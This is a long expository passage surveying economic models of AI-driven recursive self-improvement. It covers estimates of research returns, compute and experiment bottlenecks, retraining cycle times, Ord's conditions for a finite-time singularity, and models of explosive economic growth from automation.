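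Research effort is almost as hard to measure. Tadepalli counts staff at leading companies, but research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector have grown by only about 23% a year. Using that figure would raise the estimate of efficiency returns to about 4.4, while counting computing power for experiments as research effort would lower it to 0.8. The ratio could also be too low because staff numbers at leading companies surged recently. It equals r only when efficiency and research effort have both been growing steadily for some time, so if efficiency hasn't yet caught up with the surge, the true r is higher.

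The estimate for capability returns looks safer because it is well above 1, but it also relies on weak inputs. The figure for how much work each doubling of the time horizon automates is based on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, while real research projects can last months. METR's tasks also have a clear scope and automatic scoring, which much research lacks.

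No one has measured σ, which describes how easily one AI research task can replace another, so Tadepalli borrows a value from models of the wider economy. If σ were zero, meaning tasks could not replace each other at all, capability returns would fall to about 1.35. If the spread of task lengths were also at the bottom of Tadepalli's range, they would fall to about 0.5. Capability would become the main obstacle only if both of these inputs, or several others, had unfavorable values.

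The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, and a shortage of it could prevent an explosion even if both conditions held. The model could also understate acceleration, because it treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any person could as merely more efficient at a task people already do. Some forecasts of very rapid progress depend on such an AI.

Tadepalli suggests that governments that want to prevent an explosion should focus on efficiency. At the central estimate, reducing efficiency returns by 6% would bring them down to 1. But such a small reduction would hardly change the pace at first. With λ at 0.6, each doubling is less than 3% shorter than the one before when r is 1.07, and the same length when r is 1.

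## Experiments, computing power and the time each cycle takes

Labour is only one input to AI research. Researchers also have to test their ideas, usually by training a model and measuring how well it performs. Tests use chips and take time, so a company with unlimited AI researchers could still run short of both. Past gains in software efficiency may also have depended on ever larger training runs, which would stop growing if the supply of hardware did.

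### Whether AI labour can replace experiments

Suppose research effort, R, depends on labour, including AI researchers, and on computing power for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out what happens if computing power is fixed. The answer depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power.

If σ is above 1, labour can stand in for experiments, and progress accelerates whenever λ is larger than β, as before. If σ is exactly 1, extra labour always helps but has a weaker effect, so progress accelerates only if (1 − γ)λ > β, where γ is the share of research spending that goes on computing power. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and progress can keep accelerating only if β is negative. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers could then set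 off an explosion without AI.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies responded to prices. Between 2014 and 2024, computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily replace researchers with computing power should respond by buying much more of it per researcher. If pay rises by 10% relative to the price of computing, and computing power per researcher rises by 20%, σ is about 2. They had 27 yearly observations covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They took pay figures from financial statements and job postings, and computing prices from chip rental rates.

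The first specification gives a σ of 2.58, so labour and computing power look like good substitutes. The second replaces computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its leading models, and gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

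The same spending can support both answers. In an invented example, researchers' pay doubles, the price of computing falls by 90%, and a company buys 1,000 times as much computing power per researcher. Computing has become 20 times cheaper relative to labour, and the company's use of it per researcher has grown by much more than that, so σ is 2.3. But if the company's best model also takes 10,000 times as much computing to train, an experiment of that size costs 500 times as much relative to pay, and the company can run a tenth as many per researcher. The number of experiments per researcher has fallen by much less than their relative price has risen, so experiments look like something the company can't do without, and σ is about 0.4.

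Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on computing power for experiments, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing power used for training, a ratio they took from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That fixed ratio makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the second estimate depends entirely on how staff numbers changed. Calculating computing prices another way lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of the threshold.

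Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They also cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs 10%, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the actual ratio had stayed the same over the years, but there is no good evidence that it did.

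### How low the ceiling might be

If σ is below 1, how far below matters a great deal. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates how much unlimited AI labour could speed up software progress on fixed hardware, giving labour and computing power equal weight. Forethought, a research organisation, also published Davidson and Houlden's simulations.

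| σ | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | 102 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Oberfield and Raval estimated a σ of about 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. That value would limit the speed-up to about six times, while Whitfill and Wu's alternative figure of 0.89 would allow more than 300 times. Whatever the ceiling, progress slows once research effort reaches it, because ideas keep getting harder to find.

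Even a σ of exactly 1 makes acceleration harder. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put computing power's share of research spending at about two thirds. Labour's share is then one third, and multiplying their estimates of r by one third brings them all below 1, with the highest falling from 1.89 to 0.63. Davidson and Houlden had already allowed for this effect, but they put computing power's share at one half. Raising it to two thirds would lower their median r from 1.2 to 0.8.

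### Getting more from the same chips

Better software can reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Both inputs double, so research effort doubles whatever σ is, and the condition for acceleration is again that λ is larger than β.

This reply works only if experiments on models of a given capability stay useful. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms do not increase the number of experiments a company can run at the size of its largest model, because they make that model more capable too. Forethought answers that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI chips. If near-frontier experiments were essential,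 algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not. This is good evidence against a σ near zero, unless algorithms seemed to keep improving only because training runs grew larger.

Researchers can also test ideas on smaller models. If results from a model a thousandth of the size carry over to the largest one, a company can run a thousand times as many useful tests. A one-off gain like this raises the limit that computing power puts on progress but doesn't remove it. To keep progress accelerating, AI researchers would have to get steadily better at extrapolating from small tests.

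Better researchers choose better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. Estimates of σ from other industries measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how fast AI progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times as fast. This is only a guess, but it is already about as large as the greatest speed-up the manufacturing figure would allow.

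Current AI agents give less reason for optimism. METR measured what it cost people and AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Each 1% gain cost about $2,500 in human labour. The agents' first improvements were cheap, but Cunningham and colleagues report that their progress had roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. The agents' results come from a single run, and later models may keep finding improvements for longer.

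Forethought considers a σ between 0.83 and 1 most likely and expects computing power to matter mainly in the later stages of an explosion. With 1,000 times as much research labour, its formula implies that progress would be about 10 times as fast if σ is 0.83 and 32 times as fast if σ is 1. With 100,000 times as much, progress would be about 20 or 316 times as fast. The gap does widen as research labour grows, but the threefold difference in the early stages is already substantial. Forethought puts the chance that software alone could raise effective training computing power 100,000-fold within a year at 10–40%.

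Better evidence would have to come from experiments on research itself. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving randomly chosen researchers different computing budgets and comparing what they discover. Cunningham and colleagues propose a cheaper option, which is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### Gains that depend on scale

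Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which improvements were responsible. They removed improvements one at a time from a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Most of the improvements had each reduced the computing needed by less than half.

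Gundlach and colleagues also compared transformers with LSTMs, the main earlier design. Together, the transformer and the later improvements they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times expected from multiplying their separate gains. Including published estimates for other innovations, such as better training data, brought the total to about 76 times, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

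Their proposed explanation is that some innovations save more computing as training runs get larger. To reach one level of performance, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a modern transformer, but to reach a more demanding level it needed 29 times as much. They extended this trend to the scale of a typical notable model in 2023, which is smaller than that of the leading models. They also calculated the gain from a better balance between model size and training data, and this gain also grows with scale.

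| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale | Grows with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times | Yes |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 times | Yes |
| Other improvements included | 2.6 times | Little or not at all |
| All together | 3,360 times | Mostly |

The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total gain, measured logarithmically. Tadepalli's lowest estimate of efficiency progress is based on the same work, though the revised paper reports a total gain below the earlier figure of nearly 7,000 times.

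On this account, the transformer design from 2017 seemed to bring new algorithmic progress every year because companies kept training larger models. Whether any progress appears at all can even depend on the comparison chosen. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that all use a further innovation, mixture of experts. The models' efficiency advantage grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a factor of two when measured against ordinary transformers.

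Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of what this could mean on fixed hardware, in which capability equals min(A, T) · T, where T is the computing power for training. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further adds nothing without more chips.

Researchers with fixed hardware could still find new designs that are much better at today's scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer was already about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM at the scale of 2017. But such designs would be harder to find, because an innovation that helps a lot in a large training run may look unimpressive in a small one. Josephson (2025) also found, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale need the most computing power to find and validate. This weakens the argument that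 researchers can rely on small test models.

Researchers might respond by looking for different algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues note that companies may have developed algorithms suited to large training runs because they expected to keep adding chips. If the supply of chips were fixed, companies would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well in small runs, as academic laboratories do to some extent today. Gundlach and colleagues tested widely used innovations, so their results provide little evidence about how much such a search could find.

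The exact figures are uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated to training runs of about 10^22 operations. They did not test different training data, and they left out reinforcement learning and the reasoning models developers have introduced since 2023. But their conclusion that scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain holds when they vary the key scaling estimate by 25% in either direction. Past efficiency trends therefore probably overstate what AI researchers could achieve on fixed hardware, though nobody knows by how much.

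### Waiting for the next model

Even with enough chips, a company has to wait for results. The longest wait is often for a new model to finish training, which takes about three months for a leading system. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats research and retraining as two steps in a cycle. To double the overall pace, a company has to halve the time both steps take.

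Suppose software efficiency has to double five times before research runs twice as fast. A sixth doubling can halve the training time if a company uses the gain to train an equally capable model with half as much computation. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of its pace takes six software doublings instead of five, or 20% more.

That calculation assumes companies shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. The delay is much longer if AI takes over research suddenly while training still takes months. Forethought also simulated this case, starting with software that doubles in efficiency about once a month. The table shows how many months the model takes to reach infinity.

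| Software doublings needed to double the research pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining makes the process two to four times as long but does not stop it. Some improvements, such as better tools and more efficient ways to run an existing model, also need no retraining. But the simulations set no minimum length for a cycle, so they can still reach infinity.

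### What it would take to reach infinity

Ord examines what happens when each cycle takes a definite amount of time. The equation dA/dt = k · A^x assumes continuous feedback, so every improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next. In practice, one AI system helps build another, and the benefit arrives when the new system is ready. Let A_n be the level of AI after n cycles and T_n the length of the nth cycle, which Ord calls the generation time. The first n cycles then take a total of T_1 + T_2 + … + T_n.

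If every cycle takes six months and adds A^2 to A, then A rises from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million in two and a half years. The continuous equation with the same feedback would reach infinity after six months. With separate cycles, A stays finite because only a finite number of cycles fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if cycles get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

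Ord proves that A reaches infinity at a finite date only if two conditions hold, and that it always does so if both hold:

1. The lengths of all the cycles add up to a finite total, so infinitely many cycles fit into a finite time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps.
2. The gains from all the cycles add up without limit.

| Length of each cycle, in years | Gain from each cycle | Outcome |
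|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, … | A^2 | Grows extremely fast but is always finite |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, … | A^2 | Always finite, because the cycle lengths add up without limit |
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, … | 1 | Reaches infinity after two years |
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, … | 1, 1/2, 1/4, … | Never rises by more than 2 |

In the second row, the cycles shrink towards zero, but too slowly to keep the total time finite. The first million cycles would take about 14 years, and the total would keep rising after that. Both conditions must hold, so even enormous gains per cycle don't help if the cycles take too long. Small gains are enough if the cycles shrink quickly and the gains add up without limit.

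In 1985 Solomonoff described a process that meets both conditions. Suppose computers double in speed after two years, and AI running on those computers does the research for the next doubling. The AI then does research twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The doubling times add up to 2 + 1 + 1/2 + … = 4 years. If every doubling took two years instead, computers would be only four times as fast after four years, and growth would be exponential.

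Moravec later showed that computers don't have to improve exponentially for this to work. If the first cycle takes two years and the nth generation is n^2 times as fast as the first, all the cycles together take about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total time grows without limit.

Both models leave out the growing difficulty of chip research, the money it needs and physical limits. In both, every part of a cycle speeds up along with the researchers. If no cycle in Solomonoff's example could take less than a month, the first five doublings would take just under four years, and computers would then double in speed every month. Their speed would never become infinite, but it would increase about 4,000-fold a year.

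### Fast growth without a singularity

Double exponential growth also keeps speeding up without ever reaching infinity. Ord's equation for it is

dA/dt = A · log A

Dividing by A gives a growth rate of log A. Since A's growth rate is also the rate at which log A rises, log A grows exponentially and A grows double exponentially. The growth rate doubles each time A is squared. With x = 2, it would double each time A doubled, which happens far sooner.

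This equation could apply if A were the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rose slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of A. In continuous models, such cases occupy a narrow range between exponential and hyperbolic growth, and even weak diminishing returns could push growth below that range. Ord argues that they become the normal case once cycles take time. Any feedback strong enough to keep raising the percentage gain per cycle makes growth faster than exponential, while a minimum cycle length prevents growth from reaching infinity in finite time.

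Ord expects there to be a minimum time for each cycle of AI development. Rewriting the software that connects a model to its tools might take only seconds, but such improvements would probably run out if the model itself did not change. Designing a better training process takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. AI might shorten all of these cycles considerably without bringing them close to zero.

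Whether growth ever reaches infinity is also a poor guide to its speed. If the first cycle takes a year and the nth takes 1/n^1.01 years, both conditions can hold, but A becomes infinite only after about a century. With fixed six-month cycles, as in the earlier example, A never becomes infinite but passes three million in less than three years. Ord's theorem is therefore strong evidence against a literal singularity, but it gives little reason to expect AI progress to be slow.

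A minimum cycle length can still end the acceleration. In the trajectory that Ord finds plausible, progress speeds up as AI takes over research and shortens the cycle. Once the cycle can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential if each cycle improves AI by the same percentage, though at a much higher rate than before. The growth rate would keep rising only if each new system improved on the last by a larger percentage. Eventually progress would slow as AI approached the limits of its software, data or hardware.

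## From faster AI research to faster growth of the whole economy

An AI company can improve its software without anyone else producing more. Suppose its software becomes a thousand times as efficient, and the company uses all the extra AI labour for its own research. AI capability would grow enormously, but the economy would produce about as much food, housing and medical care as before. For economic output to rise too, AI has to produce goods and services, design chips or do research outside AI.

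In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) model this gap by dividing work into cognitive and physical tasks, each with its own level of productivity. AI improves itself at cognitive tasks, and if the feedback exponent x is above 1, cognitive productivity explodes. If production requires physical tasks, even unlimited intelligence has only a modest direct effect on output. It could still have a large indirect effect by speeding up research on physical tasks. Output would then explode soon after intelligence does, unless physical productivity has a ceiling, such as the thermodynamic limit on a power plant's efficiency.

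### Automating goods and automating ideas

Today, extra machines run into diminishing returns because there are only so many workers to use them. If machines could do every task in production, this limit would disappear, and output would be A · K, where K is the stock of machines. Suppose people invest a share s of output and machines don't wear out. The stock of machines then grows at the rate sA, and output grows at

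g + sA

where g is the growth rate of technology. If technology stands still, output grows exponentially at the rate sA. If technology keeps improving, the growth rate itself keeps rising. Starting with sA at 10% and g at 2%, output grows by 12% a year at first and by 22% a year after 35 years, when technology has doubled. The growth rate is finite on every date, and human researchers can make all the improvements.

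If AI does all the research while a fixed number of people make the goods, growth explodes only when λ is larger than β, as in the earlier model of research machines. Aghion, Jones and Jones set λ at 1, far below the American economy's estimated β of 3.4.

Automating production therefore has a more reliable effect on economic growth than automating research, although debates about an intelligence explosion mostly concern research. Trammell and Korinek describe automating production as letting capital "self-replicate" and automating research as letting it "self-improve". In a later version of their review, they conclude that fully automating production would by itself raise the growth rate dramatically, while automating research might not.

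Both examples assume that AI does every task in production or in research. With partial automation, the result depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Suppose σ is below 1, so that every task is essential. Suppose also that machines take over a constant fraction θ of the remaining human tasks each year. The share of tasks done by people then shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. If people save enough to build the machines, output grows steadily at θ/(1 − σ), even with no other technological progress. With σ at 0.5 and θ at 1%, growth is 2% a year.

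The same process in research makes effective research effort grow at a rate of θ/(1 − σ), on top of any growth in the number of researchers. In the earlier example with λ = 1, β = 3 and 1% more researchers each year, this raises long-run growth from 0.33% to 1%. Aghion, Jones and Jones treat AI as the latest stage in two centuries of automation, during which frontier growth had no lasting acceleration. On these assumptions, AI could continue that pattern.

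If σ is exactly 1, growth can explode before machines do every task. The condition is again ξ/(1 − α) > β, where α and ξ now stand for the shares of production tasks and research tasks that machines do. If machines do half of each, the left side is 1, so growth explodes only if β is below 1. If β is 3.4 and machines do half of research tasks, they would have to do more than 85% of production tasks for growth to explode. Philip Trammell found and corrected an error in the published proof that output becomes infinite at a finite date under this condition.

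### Three arguments for growth of 30% a year

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give three arguments that AI able to replace human workers could cause explosive growth, in the forecaster's sense of 30% a year.

The first is that AI would turn labour into something people can accumulate. A richer economy could then buy more workers as well as more machines. Let output be A · K^b, where K now includes AI workers as well as machines, and suppose spending on research rises with output. If every input that money can buy rises by 1%, output rises by b% directly and eventually by another r% through better technology. Growth accelerates if

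b + r > 1

Erdil and Besiroglu take r to be 0.32 for the whole economy, so b only has to be above 0.68. They see good reason to expect b to be near 1, since doubling the number of factories, machines and AI workers should double output. Scarce land or energy could lower b, but even 0.9 would be well above 0.68.

This version includes research funded by output, but if b is 1, growth accelerates even when AI does no research. Suppose a fixed number of people do all the research, β is 3.4 and technology initially improves by 1% a year. After a century, technology is about 55% better. Because output is A · K, this raises a growth rate of 30% to about 46%. Research becomes essential when b is below 1, because better technology must then offset the diminishing returns to adding machines and AI workers.

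In their second argument, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how fast the economy could grow if technology stayed fixed. They assume the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, so adding one AI worker would cost about $15,000 at 2023 computing prices. Because AI workers would cost so little compared with what they produce, an economy that saved 20% of its output could expand its workforce and other capital fast enough to grow by a steady 30% a year.

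The result depends heavily on the cost of an AI worker. If matching a brain takes 10^16 operations a second, at the high end of the estimates used, an AI worker costs $150,000 and people would have to save their entire output. Falling prices could solve this problem. With an estimated halving time of 2.5 years, the cost would drop below $10,000 within a decade. Some AI workers would also need robots. An industrial robot for a job such as spot welding cost around $100,000, and adding one to every $15,000 AI worker would raise the necessary saving rate from 20% to about 83%. However, plenty of work needs no robot, and mass production should make robots cheaper.

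The 20% figure also leaves out wear and replacement. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if AI workers and capital lost 30% of their value each year, the saving rate would have to reach about 40%, which some East Asian economies have achieved. The 40% figure seems more appropriate for AI because their own estimate of computing costs assumes that chips last three years. They also concede that making each person much richer may be harder than supporting more people at the same income, especially if AI does not improve the quality of goods.

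The third argument is that rapid automation could produce a large one-off gain. Let h be the share of tasks that AI cannot do. If AI labour on all other tasks is practically unlimited and people move to the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of up to 1/h^(1/(1−σ)).

| Share of tasks left to people | σ | Largest rise in output | Annual growth if it takes 10 years | Annual growth if it takes 50 years |
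|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 100 times | 58% | 10% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 8 times | 23% | 4% |

This gain doesn't require full automation or better technology outside AI, but it lasts only while automation continues. Its size also depends on the supply of chips. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers, far fewer than the human workforce. They consider the argument from automation the weakest of their three, partly because nobody knows how long automation would take.

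They think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI becomes able to do most or all human work, and they consider any probability below 20% unreasonably low. If AI gets that far, the case for a large acceleration is strong, because accumulating AI labour has much the same effect in many different models. The case for 30% growth is weaker, because it depends on the cost of an AI worker and on how quickly people build them.

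### The technological and economic feedback loops

These arguments treat AI labour as one more kind of capital and largely leave out how AI research makes that labour cheaper. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes both. Its model has one sector that produces goods and services and three that do research, on AI software, computer hardware and all other technology. Progress in one kind of research can speed up the others by providing more AI labour.

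Growth becomes explosive, in the theorist's sense, if

fY + rS · fS + rH · fH + rA · fA/(1 − α) > 1

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| fY | Share of tasks in producing goods and services that AI does |
| fS | Share of software research tasks that AI does |
| fH | Share of hardware research tasks that AI does |
| fA | Share of tasks in all other research that AI does |
| rS, rH, rA | Returns to research on software, hardware and all other technology |
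| α | Capital's share of output |

The condition follows from tracing the effects of 1% more AI labour:

1. Software research effort rises by fS%, so software eventually becomes rS · fS% more efficient.
2. Hardware research effort rises by fH%, so the computing power that a dollar buys eventually rises by rH · fH%.
3. AI workers in ordinary production raise output by fY%, once the economy has built the extra machines and buildings that higher output pays for.
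4. Other research improves technology by rA · fA%. Output rises by more than this, because better technology also makes extra capital worthwhile, so the full effect is rA · fA/(1 − α)%.
5. Higher output pays for proportionally more chips.

The amount of AI labour is the product of software efficiency, the computing power a dollar buys and the number of dollars spent on chips, so percentage gains in the three add up. If a 1% increase in AI labour leads to further gains that total more than 1%, each round of gains is larger than the last, and growth accelerates.

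The software and hardware terms make up the technological feedback loop, in which AI research directly produces better AI. The other two terms work through the economic feedback loop, in which AI raises output and output pays for more AI. The condition depends on the sum of the two loops, so neither has to meet it alone.

### How little automation could cross the line

Davidson and colleagues set rS at 1, rH at 5 and the whole multiplier on fA at 0.53. The multiplier on fY is always 1. The hardware value of 5 matches the earlier estimate for computer chips, and the value of 0.53 for other research is close to the economy-wide figure after allowing for capital.

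If AI does the same share f of tasks in every sector, the condition is

f · (1 + 1 + 5 + 0.53) > 1

This holds once f exceeds about 13%. If AI does all software research but nothing else, the sum is exactly 1, so the economy sits on the line. Adding 5% automation in the other three sectors brings it to

1 + 0.05 · (5 + 1 + 0.53) = 1.33

Hardware research is a small part of the economy but contributes 0.25 of the additional 0.33. AI could reach the line by doing a fifth of hardware research and nothing else. Because hardware research contributes so much, the result depends heavily on rH. If rH were 2.6, the lowest of the earlier estimates for chips, instead of 5, AI would have to do about 19% of tasks in every sector instead of 13%.

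Forethought reached a similar ranking in a piece that drew on early mathematical work by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, who co-wrote the paper. It gave software a 50% chance of sustaining accelerating AI progress by itself, better chip technology 65%, and the production of more chips 80%.

The estimates of software returns described earlier fall on both sides of 1. The table shows how the condition differs between the figure for chess software (0.83) and the highest central estimate for language models (1.89).

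| | rS = 0.83 | rS = 1 | rS = 1.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with full software automation only | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.89 |
| Sum with 5% automation elsewhere as well | 1.16 | 1.33 | 2.22 |
| Automation needed elsewhere if AI does all software research | 2.6% | Any amount above zero | None |
| Equal automation needed in every sector | 13.6% | 13.3% | 11.9% |

With 5% automation elsewhere, growth explodes at all three values for software returns. Uncertainty about these returns therefore matters much less here than in the debate about a software intelligence explosion, where the outcome depends on where in the same range the true value lies.

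Ho and Whitfill's correction for the computing power that experiments need could still change the result. With their highest corrected estimate, 0.63, and 5% automation elsewhere, the sum is 0.96, just below the threshold. This sum is somewhat too pessimistic because they assumed a fixed supply of hardware. In the economy-wide model, better and more plentiful chips would also allow more experiments.

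This form of the condition also assumes that σ between tasks is 1, but Davidson and colleagues find that their result still holds with stronger bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

### From more AI labour to more output

Crossing the threshold for explosive growth does not mean that output will soon grow quickly. If AI does all software research and nothing else, an rS of 1.89 makes AI software grow explosively, but fY and fA are zero, so output does not change.

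With 5% automation outside software, steps 3 and 4 imply that 1% more AI labour eventually raises output by 0.05 + 0.05 · 0.53, or about 0.077%. A thousandfold increase would raise output by only about 70%. For output to grow by 30% in a year, AI labour would have to grow about 30-fold in that year, and by more if capital and other technology took time to catch up. AI could therefore improve extraordinarily fast for some time before much of the effect appeared in growth statistics.

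In a simulation based on recent trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research, with 5% automation in the other sectors, leads to a singularity within six years, meaning that growth in the model becomes infinite. Because there is so little automation outside software, most of the rise in output should come near the end of the six years.

The simulation assumes that the economy grows steadily until all the automation arrives at once. AI companies have in fact been expanding their research rapidly, and AI is taking over tasks step by step. The sudden start gives software research a huge increase in labour on the first day, while gradual automation would spread that increase over years. The simulation also uses investment rates that its authors call unrealistic. These assumptions affect when an explosion happens much more than whether it happens,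 which depends on the shares of tasks that AI does and the returns to research. The six-year estimate therefore relies on favourable assumptions, and the six years start from a degree of automation that AI research has not yet reached.

### GATE and the role of investment

*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, approaches the same question through investment. In the model, spending on chips and AI research increases effective computing power. Some of that power goes to larger training runs, which let AI do a larger share of tasks, and the rest runs AI workers on those tasks. AI workers, people and ordinary capital then produce output, some of which is reinvested in AI.

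An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to maximize a typical household's consumption over time, giving less weight to later consumption. The planner can't expand computing power or other capital instantly, because faster expansion costs more. The default elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.61, low enough that tasks AI can't yet do hold back output.

*GATE* leaves out automated research on technology outside AI (fA is zero in the notation of Davidson and colleagues). Its designers explain that including it would often produce hyperbolic growth, and that unlimited future consumption makes the planner's problem very hard to solve. Software research in the model also depends on money instead of AI labour, so better software speeds up later software research only by first raising output. Potlogea and Ho (2025) conclude in *AI and explosive growth redux* that this makes the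 usual kind of software intelligence explosion impossible in the model. Software could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew by more than 1,000%.

Potlogea and Ho report that, with the default settings, growth can still exceed 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks, and 30% a year when it can do around 50–70%. Much of this early growth looks like the one-off gain in Erdil and Besiroglu's third argument. With σ at 0.61, unlimited AI labour on 30% of tasks can raise the economy's total labour input about 2.5-fold. If that happens over five years, labour input grows by about 20% a year.

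Potlogea and Ho then added three obstacles:

- AI developers count only a tenth of the effect of their research spending.
- Investors think there is a 50% chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks.
- Workers whose tasks AI takes over never move to other tasks.

With all three obstacles in place, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation. The result is less robust than this suggests, because it still rests on the generous assumptions that AI can eventually do every task if it has enough computing power and that it can replace people in physical work without robots.

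The model's predictions for investment are hard to believe. In the default simulation, the planner should have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about 24% of world output. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so bringing full automation forward by even a few years could justify enormous spending. But companies had announced far less. The $500 billion Stargate project, for example, was about a fiftieth of the planner's figure. Adding the first two obstacles lowers the planner's investment only to about 15% of world output.

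Potlogea and Ho suspect that investors are undervaluing AI, but the model may instead leave out something that investors can see. Either way, actual growth depends on actual investment, so this gap makes the model's dates less reliable. Potlogea and Ho consider the model's default prediction of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and Epoch AI advises against treating any of its results as precise forecasts.

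Other models based on standard growth theory give much lower figures. RAND, a policy research organisation, compared a world in which AI only assists people with one in which it can replace them completely. In the simulations, full autonomy added a mean of 3.8 percentage points to annual growth and a median of 2.6. RAND describes this as an upper bound on the economic benefits, because it assumes that developers make such AI safe and deploy it successfully.

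## Weak links and other limits on economy-wide growth

The highest growth forecasts assume that AI will eventually do almost every task. Computers give some idea of what happens when machines do only some tasks extremely well. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) attributes this to weak links, which are essential tasks that improve slowly and limit total output. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones thinks AI may well raise growth above the 2% a year of the past 150 years, but the large gains would come late because machines would first have to take over nearly all of the weak links.

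The idea of weak links comes from Michael Kremer's O-ring theory. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) explains that O-rings were the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. No improvement to the rest of the shuttle could have made up for a bad seal. In growth models, every task is essential in this way when σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1.

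### What unlimited output of some tasks is worth

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much output would rise if AI made some tasks infinitely productive and nothing else changed. Let U be the output of those tasks, V the output of all other tasks and Y total output. Then

Y^(−k) = a · U^(−k) + b · V^(−k), where k = (1 − σ)/σ

The constants a and b are weights. In competitive markets, each term's share of the right-hand side equals that group's share of total costs. If s is the cost share of the tasks that AI takes over, the V term therefore equals (1 − s) · Y^(−k). As U becomes infinite, the U term falls to zero and only the V term is left. Solving for the new level of output gives

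New output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. Workers earn about two thirds of GDP. Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for cognitive tasks, so s is one third for all cognitive labour.

| σ | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3 and put the gain from cognitive labour at 18%. Conversable Economist reports that Jones's essay also has an example in which AI replaces half of all economic inputs and GDP rises by 19%. The formula gives 19% if σ is 0.2.

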